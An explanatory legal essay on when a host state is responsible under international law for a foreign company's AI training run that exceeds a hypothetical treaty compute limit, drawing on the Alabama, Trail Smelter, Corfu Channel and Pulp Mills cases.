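# Host-State Responsibility for Foreign-Directed AI Training: Due Diligence in International Law

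## The question and the basic law of state responsibility

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it then owes them. Several of its leading cases concern private people who used one country as a base for injuring another. Foreign-directed AI training could produce similar disputes, because a company can direct a training run from one country on computers in another. If governments ever agree to limit the size of such runs, they will need to know whether the country hosting the computers is responsible when a foreign company exceeds the limit.

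### An example: 1,000 rented chips

Suppose a company from state B rents 1,000 AI chips in a data center in state A. Each chip is about as fast as Nvidia's widely used H100. The company's engineers never travel to A. They log in remotely and train a model with 2×10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of a training run's size. States have agreed on a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the run is twice the permitted size.

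Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed this limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a model treaty. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. The ceiling is low compared with the roughly 4×10^24 FLOP that they estimate it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The company in the example is using half as much compute as that.

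How long the run takes depends on the speed of the chips and on how much of that speed the engineers can actually use:

1,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 40% = 3.96×10^17 operations per second

2×10^24 ÷ 3.96×10^17 ≈ 5.05 million seconds, or about 58 days

The 990 trillion is roughly the H100's rated peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The 40% is the assumed share of that peak achieved in practice, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The run would take 78 days at 30% and 47 days at 50%.

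The total passes 10^22 after about seven hours and 10^24 on the thirtieth day. A government that learns of the run in its second week can still keep it under the limit, but by the sixth week it can only stop a violation that has already begun. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need about ten years to do the same work. Scher and colleagues price 16 chips at about $500,000, so the thousand in the example would cost about $31 million.

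Four actors are involved, and it is easy to blame one for what another did. State A is the host state, where the computers are located and where police and regulators can reach them. State B is the home state, where the company has its legal seat and its management. The company chose the size of the training run and gave the orders. The cloud provider, a private business in A, owns the chips and rents them out. It knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer has, but not necessarily what they are computing. Only the company is sure to know the FLOP count. State A may know only what is in a building permit and an electricity contract.

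### No treaty in force limits training

As of December 2026, the run in the example would break no international limit, because none exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing. Calling the run "prohibited" therefore assumes that an agreement of this kind has come into force, sets a limit of 10^24, and has at least some states as parties.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the closest thing to a general AI treaty. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence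 and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on May 15, 2026. The convention is therefore not yet in force, although some accounts treat it as if it were.

Even in force, the convention would be of little use against the company in the example. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, it covers activities in the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no limit on computation. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which normally includes training runs.

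### When a state is responsible

The general rules are in the International Law Commission (ILC)'s *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually shortened to the Articles on State Responsibility. The ILC is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, a state commits such an act when conduct, either an action or an omission, is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

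The Articles are not a treaty, and states have argued for more than twenty years about whether to make them one. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a record of the General Assembly legal committee's debate in late 2025, shows some delegations asking for a convention and others worrying that negotiations would undo parts of a text that courts already cite often. Some of the latter said that the Articles largely reflect customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states follow them in the belief that they are law. Others pointed out that courts have relied on certain provisions much less than on the rest. The committee postponed the question until 2028. The debate casts little doubt on Articles 1 and 2, which are among the most firmly established rules in the field.

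Attribution means treating an act as the state's own. A state answers for its organs: ministries, police, courts, parliament, local authorities. It also answers for private persons who exercise governmental powers, or who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise private conduct stays private, even if it takes place on the state's territory under a license that the state issued. In the example nothing ties the company to A's government, so the training is not A's act. The same holds for the cloud provider, unless A's officials directed it to take the job. (The company's ties to the government of B are another matter and do not affect A's position.)

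That leaves the conduct of A's own officials over those 58 days. A ministry may have received a warning from another government and never opened a file on it, or parliament may never have required cloud providers to report large customers. Such omissions would be attributable to A, because ministries and parliaments are organs of the state. Breach is harder to establish, because an omission is wrongful only if some rule obliged the state to act, and it is not obvious which rule obliged A to do anything about a training run.

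The case of the American hostages in Tehran shows both elements at work. Militants seized the United States embassy in November 1979. In its 1980 judgment the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, because nothing established that the militants were then acting for the state. It held Iran responsible all the same, for failing to protect the embassy. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, draws from the case the two facts that mattered: the authorities knew of the harm and had the capacity to act. (The court did attribute the later occupation to Iran, once the country's leaders had endorsed it.)

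State A would be in Iran's position at the first stage, responsible for its own inaction and not for what the private group did. But Iran was a party to treaties that expressly required it to protect foreign embassies, so the court easily found the obligation. No treaty in force gives State A an equivalent duty concerning data centers.

Lawyers express this as a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out states' obligations, such as protecting embassies, refraining from force, and keeping pollution out of a neighbor's river. Secondary rules determine when a state has breached a primary rule and what follows. The Articles on State Responsibility contain only secondary rules, so they don't establish whether A had to stop the run. Anyone who wants to hold A responsible has to find a primary rule in another source.

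### Due diligence, conduct and result

The primary rule most likely to apply to a host state is a duty of due diligence, which is the care a state must take to prevent or stop wrongful or harmful conduct by others. A state breaches this duty by failing to take that care, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach.

An obligation of this type is an obligation of conduct, which a state satisfies by making proper efforts, whereas an obligation of result requires the state to achieve the outcome. Suppose A has promised that no run above 10^24 FLOP will take place on its territory. If that is a promise of result, A is in breach on the thirtieth day, however hard its inspectors worked. If it is a promise of conduct, breach depends on what A did, including whether it had a reporting law, whether anyone enforced it, and how officials responded to the warning. A might then not be in breach if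 a company evaded its precautions by hiding the run behind a dozen shell customers.

A treaty's wording does not always show which kind of obligation it creates. Even a duty to "ensure" something can be a duty of conduct, as the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found in its 2011 advisory opinion on states' duties over the mining companies they sponsor. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's work on due diligence, lists which treaty language triggers the duty among the questions still open. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European government lawyers, Ridings (2025) gives the courts' wording of the standard: "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

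That language is demanding, but what a state must do depends on the risk, the urgency, the available technology and the state's own means. A poor state with one data center need not do everything a rich state with hundreds must do. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ looked for vigilant enforcement as well as suitable rules. It also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. This is probably the closest the court has come to the host state's situation, because the state's responsibility would rest on its own failure to regulate, without any need to attribute the companies' emissions to it. However, the opinion rests on an established duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and no court has decided whether a comparable duty applies to training a model. The court called the standard "stringent",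 but Ridings notes that it never explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

There is a more basic disagreement about what sort of rule due diligence is. Some treat it as a duty in its own right, which requires a state to take care that its territory is not used as a base for violating other states' rights. Others treat it only as a standard for judging how well a state meets a separate obligation, such as preventing pollution or genocide. In a Cambridge lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) describes a shift among scholars over several decades from the first view to the second. Many governments still describe a freestanding duty in their statements on cyberattacks.

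The outcome for state A could depend on whether due diligence is a freestanding duty or only a standard of performance. If it is a freestanding duty, a complaining state can start from A's lack of care and then argue about whether the training run threatened the complaining state's rights. If it is only a standard, the complaining state must first identify an obligation that the standard applies to, and without a treaty it may not find one. The usual candidate is the no-harm rule, the customary rule that a state must not let activities on its territory cause significant harm to other states.

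Some scholars would go further and make due diligence a secondary rule, a general test of when states answer for the behavior of private actors. The ILC has not ruled this out, and Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position. But in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) also notes that most states in the climate proceedings tied due diligence to primary obligations, and that the ILC had earlier removed fault and negligence from the secondary rules. He offers a workable arrangement in which the no-harm rule is the broad foundation, the duty to prevent environmental damage is one elaboration of it, and due diligence is the standard for judging compliance. This seems the safer way to analyze the example, because it separates whether A owed other states anything from whether A did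 enough, and a state could win on either question. The ILC took up the topic in 2025 and is years from an answer. Its project guide, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists the outcome as "Work in progress".

### Who is bound by the agreement

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents.

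If A has joined the agreement limiting AI training, the primary rule is in the text, and most of the argument will be about whether A's efforts met it. If A has not joined, the agreement gives it no duties, even if B and a hundred other states have joined. The run may then be prohibited for B but lawful under A's legislation. The non-party is the harder case in law and probably the more important one in practice, because a company that wants to escape the limit has every reason to look for such a host. A treaty rule can come to bind non-parties as custom, but this requires a body of state practice followed in the belief that the law requires it, and a newly negotiated FLOP limit would have no such practice behind it.

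Lawyers could take four main positions on the example:

- General international law already binds A, because no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, whatever treaties it has or has not signed.
- Only a treaty can bind A, because custom has no rule about the size of a computation and states are free to allow whatever they have not agreed to forbid.
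- A should be strictly liable, paying for any damage the run causes even if its officials took every reasonable precaution.
- Responsibility belongs mainly with B, whose government has the firmest hold on the company that ordered the run.

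## Four disputes that shaped the duty: Alabama, Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel, Pulp Mills

Much of the argument over these positions relies on four older disputes, about a warship, a smelter, a minefield and a pair of pulp mills. In each, a state complained that another state had let people use its territory in ways that harmed or might harm the complaining state. Private companies carried out the activity in three of them, and in the fourth nobody proved who laid the mines. Applying these disputes to a data center means arguing by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on facts that short summaries tend to leave out.

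### The Alabama: a warship for foreign customers

Britain declared itself neutral in the American Civil War on May 13, 1861. The Confederate states could build few ships themselves, so they sent agents to British yards. One of these agents, a naval officer named James Bullock, ordered a steam warship from Laird's yard at Birkenhead, across the river from Liverpool, to hunt American merchant ships. Its yard number was 290. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 already prohibited anyone from equipping a ship in Britain for war against a country with which Britain was at peace.

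The United States found out early and complained repeatedly. The British government's account, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Statement of facts relative to the Alabama*, reproduces the correspondence almost day by day. On June 24, 1862, the foreign secretary, Earl Russell, received a note from Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, enclosing a report from Thomas Dudley, the consul in Liverpool. Russell forwarded it the next day. Within a week the government's law officers advised that, if Adams had his facts right, building the ship plainly violated the Act and customs should investigate.

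Customs officers could enter the yard whenever they liked. They reported that the builders did not hide that No. 290 was a warship but would not discuss where it was going. The officers thought this was not enough to detain the ship, and Russell suggested that Dudley supply evidence.

Dudley's first statement, on July 9, named Bullock as the man in charge but consisted largely of what informants had told him in confidence. The customs solicitor dismissed it as hearsay and warned that a collector who seized the ship and then lost in court would have to pay damages. On July 21 Dudley submitted six sworn statements, including one from a sailor, William Passmore, who said the ship's captain had hired him to fight for the South. Customs lawyers still thought the evidence was too weak. Robert Collier, a senior barrister whom the Americans had consulted, found it hard to imagine a stronger case.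 He wrote on July 23 that the Act was "little better than a dead letter" if the government would not enforce it here.

The law officers came to a similar view on July 29 and recommended that the authorities seize the ship "without loss of time". The ship had left Liverpool that morning on what looked like a trial trip. On July 31, customs ordered officers at Liverpool and Cork, and then at ports in Wales, to detain it, but it had left the Welsh coast by the time officers got there.

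A ship called No. 290 left England unarmed. Two other ships, the Agrippina and the Bahama, brought its armament to it near Terceira in the Azores, and it became the Confederate cruiser Alabama. *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)*, an annotated text of the decision that followed, reports that the Alabama is said to have captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

After the war, the two governments agreed in the 1871 Treaty of Washington to send the American claims to five arbitrators, who would apply three rules. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was intended for war against a friendly power, and to prevent such a vessel from leaving. It could not let either side use its ports as a base of naval operations. And it had to use due diligence over everyone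 in its jurisdiction to prevent violations of these duties.

Under the phrase "reasonable ground to believe", a government cannot wait for proof that would convict someone, but it need not act against a ship it has no reason to suspect. Britain stressed this protection for the neutral in an argument to the tribunal, which The Gazette printed. It argued that due diligence presupposes a reasonable ground of belief, even where the rule does not mention one. It also maintained that it had accepted the rules voluntarily and retrospectively, and that they did not state a duty it had owed in 1862. This reservation limits the case's value as evidence of a general duty.

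On September 14, 1872, the arbitrators in Geneva held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that either belligerent would face if the neutral failed to do so. The risk to American shipping was large, so Britain owed great care. But it failed to take effective measures "in due time" after being warned, issued its detention orders too late to carry out, and then admitted the Alabama to colonial ports where it could have seized the ship. All five arbitrators found against Britain on the Alabama, including the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, who gave separate reasons and refused to sign the award.

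Britain had pleaded that its officials lacked the legal power to do more, but the tribunal rejected this excuse. Britain was answerable to the United States for defects in its own law, even if that law required evidence that no consul could obtain or exposed a cautious official to a claim for damages. Parliament had by then changed the law through the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, which let the government detain a ship on reasonable and probable cause for believing that it was being built for such a purpose.

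The tribunal's decisions about the other cruisers show that Britain was not responsible for a cruiser merely because it had come from Britain. The tribunal did hold Britain responsible for the Florida, another Liverpool ship about which the Americans had warned, even though a court in Nassau had examined the ship and released it. The Shenandoah left London as a merchant ship, the Sea King, and became a cruiser near Madeira, and the tribunal held unanimously that Britain had not failed in any duty up to that point. Britain became responsible only after the ship called at Melbourne and secretly enlisted men there, which three of the five arbitrators attributed to negligence by the local authorities. The tribunal found no breach for the Georgia, the Sumter and three others.

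The tribunal ordered Britain to pay a lump sum of $15.5 million in gold for all the claims. It excluded the cost of chasing the cruisers because it could not separate this from the general cost of the war. It also unanimously refused to compensate for future earnings, which depended on "uncertain contingencies".

The actors here are similar to those in the example of the 1,000 rented chips. In both, a foreign customer gave the orders, a private local business had the equipment, and the host government had no part in the plan. The case also shows that a state can follow its usual procedures, consult its lawyers at each stage and still act too late. Thirty-five days passed between Adams's first warning about No. 290 and its escape. If state A received a warning on the day training began and took as long to act, the company would already have performed about 1.2×10^24 operations, a fifth more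 than the limit.

The weak point of the analogy is the origin of the duty, which Britain owed under rules on wartime neutrality that it had agreed to with the United States. Many states later adopted a version of those rules in the thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907, but that version requires a neutral to use "the means at its disposal" and omits the words "due diligence". The award is good authority on what diligence requires of a state that owes it, but much weaker authority for saying that a state with no treaty obligation owes diligence about a computation.

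### Trail Smelter: fumes across a border

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States. Roasting the ore released sulfur dioxide. Air moving down the Columbia River valley carried the gas into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The company raised its output in 1925 and 1926, and the damage grew until both governments acknowledged the problem.

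The United States and Canada signed a convention in Ottawa in April 1935, under which Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had caused damage since then, what Canada should pay for it, and whether the smelter had to change how it operated. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitrators spent the first week of July 1937 inspecting the valley and the plant, and then heard evidence in Spokane, Washington and Ottawa. Each government had appointed a scientist to help them.

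In their first award, in April 1938, the arbitrators found that fumes had caused damage between 1932 and October 1937. They awarded $78,000, with $62,000 for cleared farmland and $16,000 for uncleared land. The United States had asked for roughly $2 million. It recovered neither the money it had spent investigating the fumes nor a separate sum for the violation of its sovereignty, because the convention covered only damage that the smelter had caused. The arbitrators thought their data too poor for a permanent decision on the smelter's future operations, so they postponed that decision and ordered a trial period with scientific monitoring.

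The tribunal set out the famous rule in its second award, of March 1941. It held that under international law "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, or to people and property there. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The word "permit" extends the rule to private companies, and so to a state that only lets a plant operate. The two conditions keep the rule narrow. Neighboring countries constantly affect each other in small ways, and a state can complain only about serious effects. Clear and convincing evidence is also a higher standard than the ordinary civil one in American law, which requires a claimant to show only that its version is more likely than not. A farmer in Washington State who merely suspected that sulfur had stunted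 the wheat would not have met it, and the modest award shows how much of the American claim fell short.

*Trail Smelter Arbitration*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the case as the first to recognize international liability for damage to another nation even without a treaty obligation to prevent that damage. That is a fair description of the rule the tribunal stated as general law in 1941, but less fair to the case as a whole, because Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention before the arbitrators first met. The arbitrators also found no earlier international decision about air pollution, and they relied heavily on cases in which the United States Supreme Court had settled pollution disputes between American states, as the convention allowed.

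The tribunal made no finding about what Canada knew, and did not need to, because everyone knew that the smelter produced the fumes. An international commission had investigated them and reported in 1931. The tribunal also did not examine whether Canadian officials had been careless, which is one reason supporters of strict liability cite the case. But this omission is weak evidence for their view, because Canada had already agreed to pay for any damage, so the arbitrators had no reason to ask whether it was at fault.

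The most original part of the decision was the operating regime. The tribunal let the smelter stay open but ordered the company to measure wind, turbulence, temperature and sulfur dioxide. It also set hourly limits on the plant's sulfur emissions, which varied with the season, the time of day and the state of the air. If a recorder at Columbia Gardens, about halfway to the border, showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulfur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods during the growing season, with the wind in an unfavorable direction, the plant had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulfur an hour, or stop them completely when turbulence was bad. If damage still occurred, the United States was entitled to an indemnity even if the company had obeyed every limit, and the two governments would have to arrange the amount. The United States could also recover up to $7,500 a year for its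 own investigations.

The Trail Smelter tribunal imposed numerical limits, continuous measurement and an automatic cutback on a private plant through the Canadian government. An agreement that limits training could use the same method, capping computing operations instead of tons of sulfur. But the case differs from foreign-directed training in other respects. The company was Canadian, so the host state and home state were the same, and scientists could follow its gas down a valley and detect it in leaves. A training run sends nothing comparable across a border. The people who want to limit training are mostly afraid of what the finished model might do, and an injury that has not happened is difficult to establish by clear and convincing evidence.

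### Corfu Channel: mines that somebody else laid

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and Albania, killing more than forty sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the strait without Albania's permission and cut loose 22 moored mines. The Security Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the dispute to the newly created ICJ, where it became the first case between states that the court decided.

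Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Its lawyers hardly pressed the suggestion that Albania had laid them alone, because Albania had almost no navy. They argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's collusion, but the judges found the evidence for this insufficient. Albania could therefore be responsible only for a failure to act, which depended on whether it had known about the mines.

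In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice addressed that question in two steps, the first of which favors the host state. The Court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. Nor does control by itself establish prima facie responsibility or shift the burden of proof, so Albania did not have to prove its ignorance.

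In the second step, the court made it easier for the victim to prove its case. A state with exclusive control of a place also controls the evidence there, which outsiders can rarely obtain. The court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse" to inferences and circumstantial evidence, but the inferences had to rest on a series of facts that pointed to the same conclusion and left no room for reasonable doubt.

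Two groups of facts satisfied the judges. The first was Albania's own behavior. It had watched the strait closely for months and insisted that foreign ships ask permission before entering its waters, and in May 1946 one of its coastal batteries had fired toward two British cruisers. A government that watched ships this closely would probably have noticed one laying mines. After the explosions, Albania protested about the British navy but did not investigate the way one would expect of a government that had just discovered someone else's minefield off its coast.

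The other was geography, as the minefield lay close to the shore, within view of places where Albania admitted to having lookouts. The court sent naval experts to the site to test what an observer could see and hear at night. They concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch in ordinary weather must have noticed the operation. The court inferred from all this that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge. Later cases addressed more directly whether a state can also be responsible for what it merely should have known.

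Albania's knowledge of the minefield gave it a duty to notify shipping in general and to warn the British squadron as it approached. The Hague Convention on mines applied only in wartime, so the court based this duty on general principles rather than a treaty. A case summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lists these principles as considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for what the court called "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That phrase has become one of the most frequently quoted in the field, though lawyers still dispute whether it creates an independent duty.

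Albania's best argument on the facts was that someone might have laid the mines only the night before. The court answered that Albania would still have had time to warn the ships. An Albanian post had sighted them nearly two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities attempted nothing in that time. Because a signal from the shore would have been enough, Albania was in breach whether or not it could have stopped the minelayers or removed the mines.

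The International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), records that the court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. The judges also decided, by fourteen to two, that British ships had been entitled to pass through the strait in October, but they held unanimously that Britain's minesweeping in November had violated Albania's sovereignty. The court did not accept the need to secure evidence as a justification for the sweep, although it used what the sweep had found. Similarly, suspecting a prohibited training run would not entitle a state to send agents into state A to examine the servers.

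In December 1949 the court fixed the compensation at £843,947. Most of this, £700,087, was for the destroyer Saumarez, which the explosion had wrecked. Another £93,812 was for repairs to the Volage, and £50,048 was for the deaths and injuries. Albania denied that the court had jurisdiction to set the amount and took no part in that stage. It did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

The case supports a claim against state A if its officials learned of the run and kept silent. It helps much less if they knew only about the data center. A lookout who sees a strange ship dropping mines at night knows that something is wrong, but every large data center is full of chips and uses a great deal of electricity, whatever its customers are computing. The complaining state would also have to name a right that the run violated. British ships had a right of passage through the strait, and the mines plainly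 interfered with it.

### Pulp Mills: a host that approved first and informed later

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, the two countries manage it through a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. Their dispute concerned two pulp mills that foreign companies planned on the Uruguayan bank near the town of Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE planned one, and the Finnish company Botnia planned the other, called Orion.

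Argentina sued Uruguay at the ICJ in May 2006, alleging that Uruguay had skipped the treaty's procedure and that the mills would pollute the river. The Spanish sponsors abandoned their project that September, ten months after construction had started (Maljean-Dubois and Richard, 2018, *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*). Botnia went ahead. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes its mill as one of the largest in the world and dates the start of production to November 2007.

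In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to cooperate, according to a press release on the judgment. The court also found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the environment.

The procedural duties follow a fixed order. A country that plans works liable to affect the river must first inform CARU, which makes a preliminary assessment of whether the other country might suffer significant damage. If so, the planning country must notify the other through CARU, with a full environmental assessment, before deciding whether the project is environmentally acceptable. The two then consult and, if they disagree, negotiate. Uruguay issued its initial environmental authorizations, to ENCE in 2003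 and to Botnia in 2005, without first informing CARU. It later allowed construction to begin while negotiations continued.

Uruguay answered that CARU had received information about the mills from the companies. The court rejected this argument because the treaty put the duty to inform on the state, and a private operator could not perform it on the state's behalf. Uruguay also relied on a 2004 understanding between the two foreign ministers that it would send Argentina information about the ENCE mill. The court did not rule out that such an arrangement could replace the treaty procedure, but this one did not help Uruguay because it had not sent the information.

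These were breaches whether or not the water was clean. Argentina also argued that a state that ignores the procedure must have failed in its duty to prevent pollution. The court agreed that the two sets of obligations were connected, since a state informs its neighbor in order to avoid damage, but it held that breaching one did not automatically mean breaching the other.

In Pulp Mills, the Court treated the substantive duty as one of due diligence. Citing Corfu Channel, it traced the customary principle of prevention to the care that a state must take over what happens on its territory. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities there that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and keep control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.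 Although the mill was Finnish-owned, Uruguay had the duty to supervise its operator, Botnia, because Botnia operated on Uruguayan territory.

The most influential passage concerns environmental impact assessment, a study that estimates the effects of a project before it goes ahead. The court said states had accepted the practice so widely that general international law may now require an assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, especially on a shared resource. A state that skips the study has not exercised due diligence. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue while the plant operates. General law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so a state could formally meet this duty with a fairly poor study. The court left the content to each state's own legislation, but said it should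 suit the nature and size of the project and its likely effects.

Argentina attacked the quality of Uruguay's assessments. It said that officials had not properly considered other sites for the mill and had not consulted the people it would affect. The court rejected both points on the facts. It then examined discharges from the working mill, using just under two years of data. Argentina pointed to phosphorus in the river and to a large bloom of algae in February 2009. The judges found that phosphorus from other sources was already high and that the evidence did not link the bloom to the mill. They also found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had been careless. Argentina had the burden of proof, and its appeal to precaution under scientific uncertainty did not shift that burden to Uruguay.

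Two of the dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the court had handled the science badly. Both countries had submitted thousands of pages of technical material, and the court assessed it without appointing its own experts, although it had appointed experts in Corfu Channel. The criticism is strong, and it would be stronger in a case about AI training, in which judges might have to decide from server logs how many operations a company had performed.

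Argentina won on procedure but received no money. The court held that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction, the legal term for a remedy that acknowledges a wrong without compensation. It also refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, because Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution and dismantling the mill would have been out of proportion to a failure to inform.

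Uruguay had licensed the pulp mills itself, so its knowledge of them was never in doubt. The case added a duty to find out about the risks of a project before approving it. In the Alabama dispute, British officials in 1862 could wait until someone gave them grounds for suspicion, and in Corfu Channel the court in 1949 asked what Albania had actually noticed. If the duty to assess risks beforehand covered large training runs, state A might be at fault before the first operation, for approving the data center without asking what its customers could do with it. But the court was writing about industrial activities and environmental damage, and it did not take the further step of extending the duty to computation.

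It is hard to draw a general rule for the example from these disputes. In the Alabama and Pulp Mills disputes, foreign companies or customers used the host's territory, as the company from state B does, but the main obligations came from treaties between the two parties. The tribunals in Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel did state general duties, but the facts of those cases are much less like a remote training run.

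| Case | What it contributes | Finding on knowledge | Remedy | How closely the facts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama (1872) | Care in proportion to risk; weak domestic law is no excuse | Repeated warnings gave Britain reasonable ground to believe | $15.5 million in gold | Close on the actors: foreign customer, private local supplier, passive host. The duty came from agreed rules on wartime neutrality |
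| Trail Smelter (1938, 1941) | A state may not permit serious cross-border injury that clear and convincing evidence establishes | None needed; the source was obvious | $78,000, after an agreed $350,000, and an operating regime | Partial: a private plant, but a local company and physical, measurable damage |
| Corfu Channel (1949) | A state may not knowingly allow acts against other states' rights, and must warn of a known danger | Control of territory is not enough; circumstantial evidence proved that Albania knew | £843,947 | Partial: the host did not act itself, but the danger was visible from the shore and violated a clear right |
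| Pulp Mills (2010) | Vigilance over private operators, prior impact assessment, and a duty to inform that companies cannot perform for the state | Not in dispute; Uruguay had licensed the mills | A declaration of breach, no money | Close on ownership: foreign companies on the host's territory. The host had approved the projects, and a river treaty set the procedure |

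## The view that general international law already binds the host state

Supporters of this view argue that the general rules of international law cover whatever a state does or allows on its territory, including activities that nobody imagined when the rules formed, so they do not need a precedent that exactly matches a data center. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, made this argument about hostile computer operations. In their view, a general rule applies to a new technology by default, unless a more specific rule displaces it or states have agreed on an exception. On this view, State A would have to show that states had exempted training runs from the duties they already owe one another, and it would not be enough that no treaty it has signed mentions training runs.

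Coco and de Souza Dias found that a "patchwork" of older duties already binds states online, each requiring a state to take reasonable steps against some kind of harm. They thought the debate about cyberattacks had focused too much on whether a rule called "cyber due diligence" existed, with many lawyers assuming that without one, states had no binding duty of care online. The patchwork includes the Corfu Channel duty not to knowingly let others use one's territory against the rights of other states, the no-harm rule, duties under human rights law, and duties under the law of armed conflict, which has little bearing on a commercial training run. The duties have different conditions, so a claim against A that fails under one may succeed under another.

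Coco and Dias (2024) applied the same approach to AI in a later chapter, *'Handle with Care'*. They argue that international law requires states to take care over the design, development and deployment of AI systems, through measures such as impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. But nearly all their examples involve AI already in use, such as recommendation algorithms that spread election disinformation, software that extracts private data about people abroad, or facial recognition applied to ethnic groups it was never trained to recognize. They wrote the chapter in July 2021, when few people outside the industry had heard of large training runs. The company in the example of the 1,000 rented chips is still making its model and has not used it against anyone. Supporters can rely on the word "development", but they must make most of the argument about training themselves.

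### The Corfu formula as a free-standing duty

The idea that a state must protect other states' rights on its territory is older than the Corfu Channel case. In 1928 the Swiss jurist Max Huber, deciding whether the United States or the Netherlands owned the island of Palmas, wrote that a state's exclusive right to act on its territory has a corollary, the duty to protect the rights of other states there. This reasoning fits a data center quite well. Other governments may not send their own police into A, so they have to rely on A's. A can hardly claim exclusive control of the building and also say that what foreigners do inside it is not its concern.

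To win on this ground, a complaining state would need to establish four things:

- The company used A's territory.
- A knew about the run, or should have known.
- The run was contrary to the complaining state's rights.
- A failed to take reasonable steps that were within its capacity.

The chips are in A, so its territory is clearly being used. The knowledge requirement may be looser than the English text of the Corfu Channel judgment suggests. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, the proposal that brought the subject before the International Law Commission, points out that the French text has no equivalent of "knowingly". Even under the English text, Coco and Dias count what a state should have known as well as what it knew. On capacity, they accept that no state has to do the impossible, but they expect each to acquire the minimum government machinery it needs to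 meet the duty.

Identifying a right that the training violates is much harder. Every state has some rights without any treaty, including the right to be free from foreign intervention in its internal affairs. Someone could use a finished model to violate these rights, but training the model in A does not itself violate them. Coco and Dias also hold that a state breaches the Corfu duty only when an act against another state's rights occurs. On their account, A would not be in breach on the thirtieth day, when the run passes 10^24 FLOP. It might be in breach months later, if the company used the model to interfere in a foreign election from the same servers and A knowingly allowed it.

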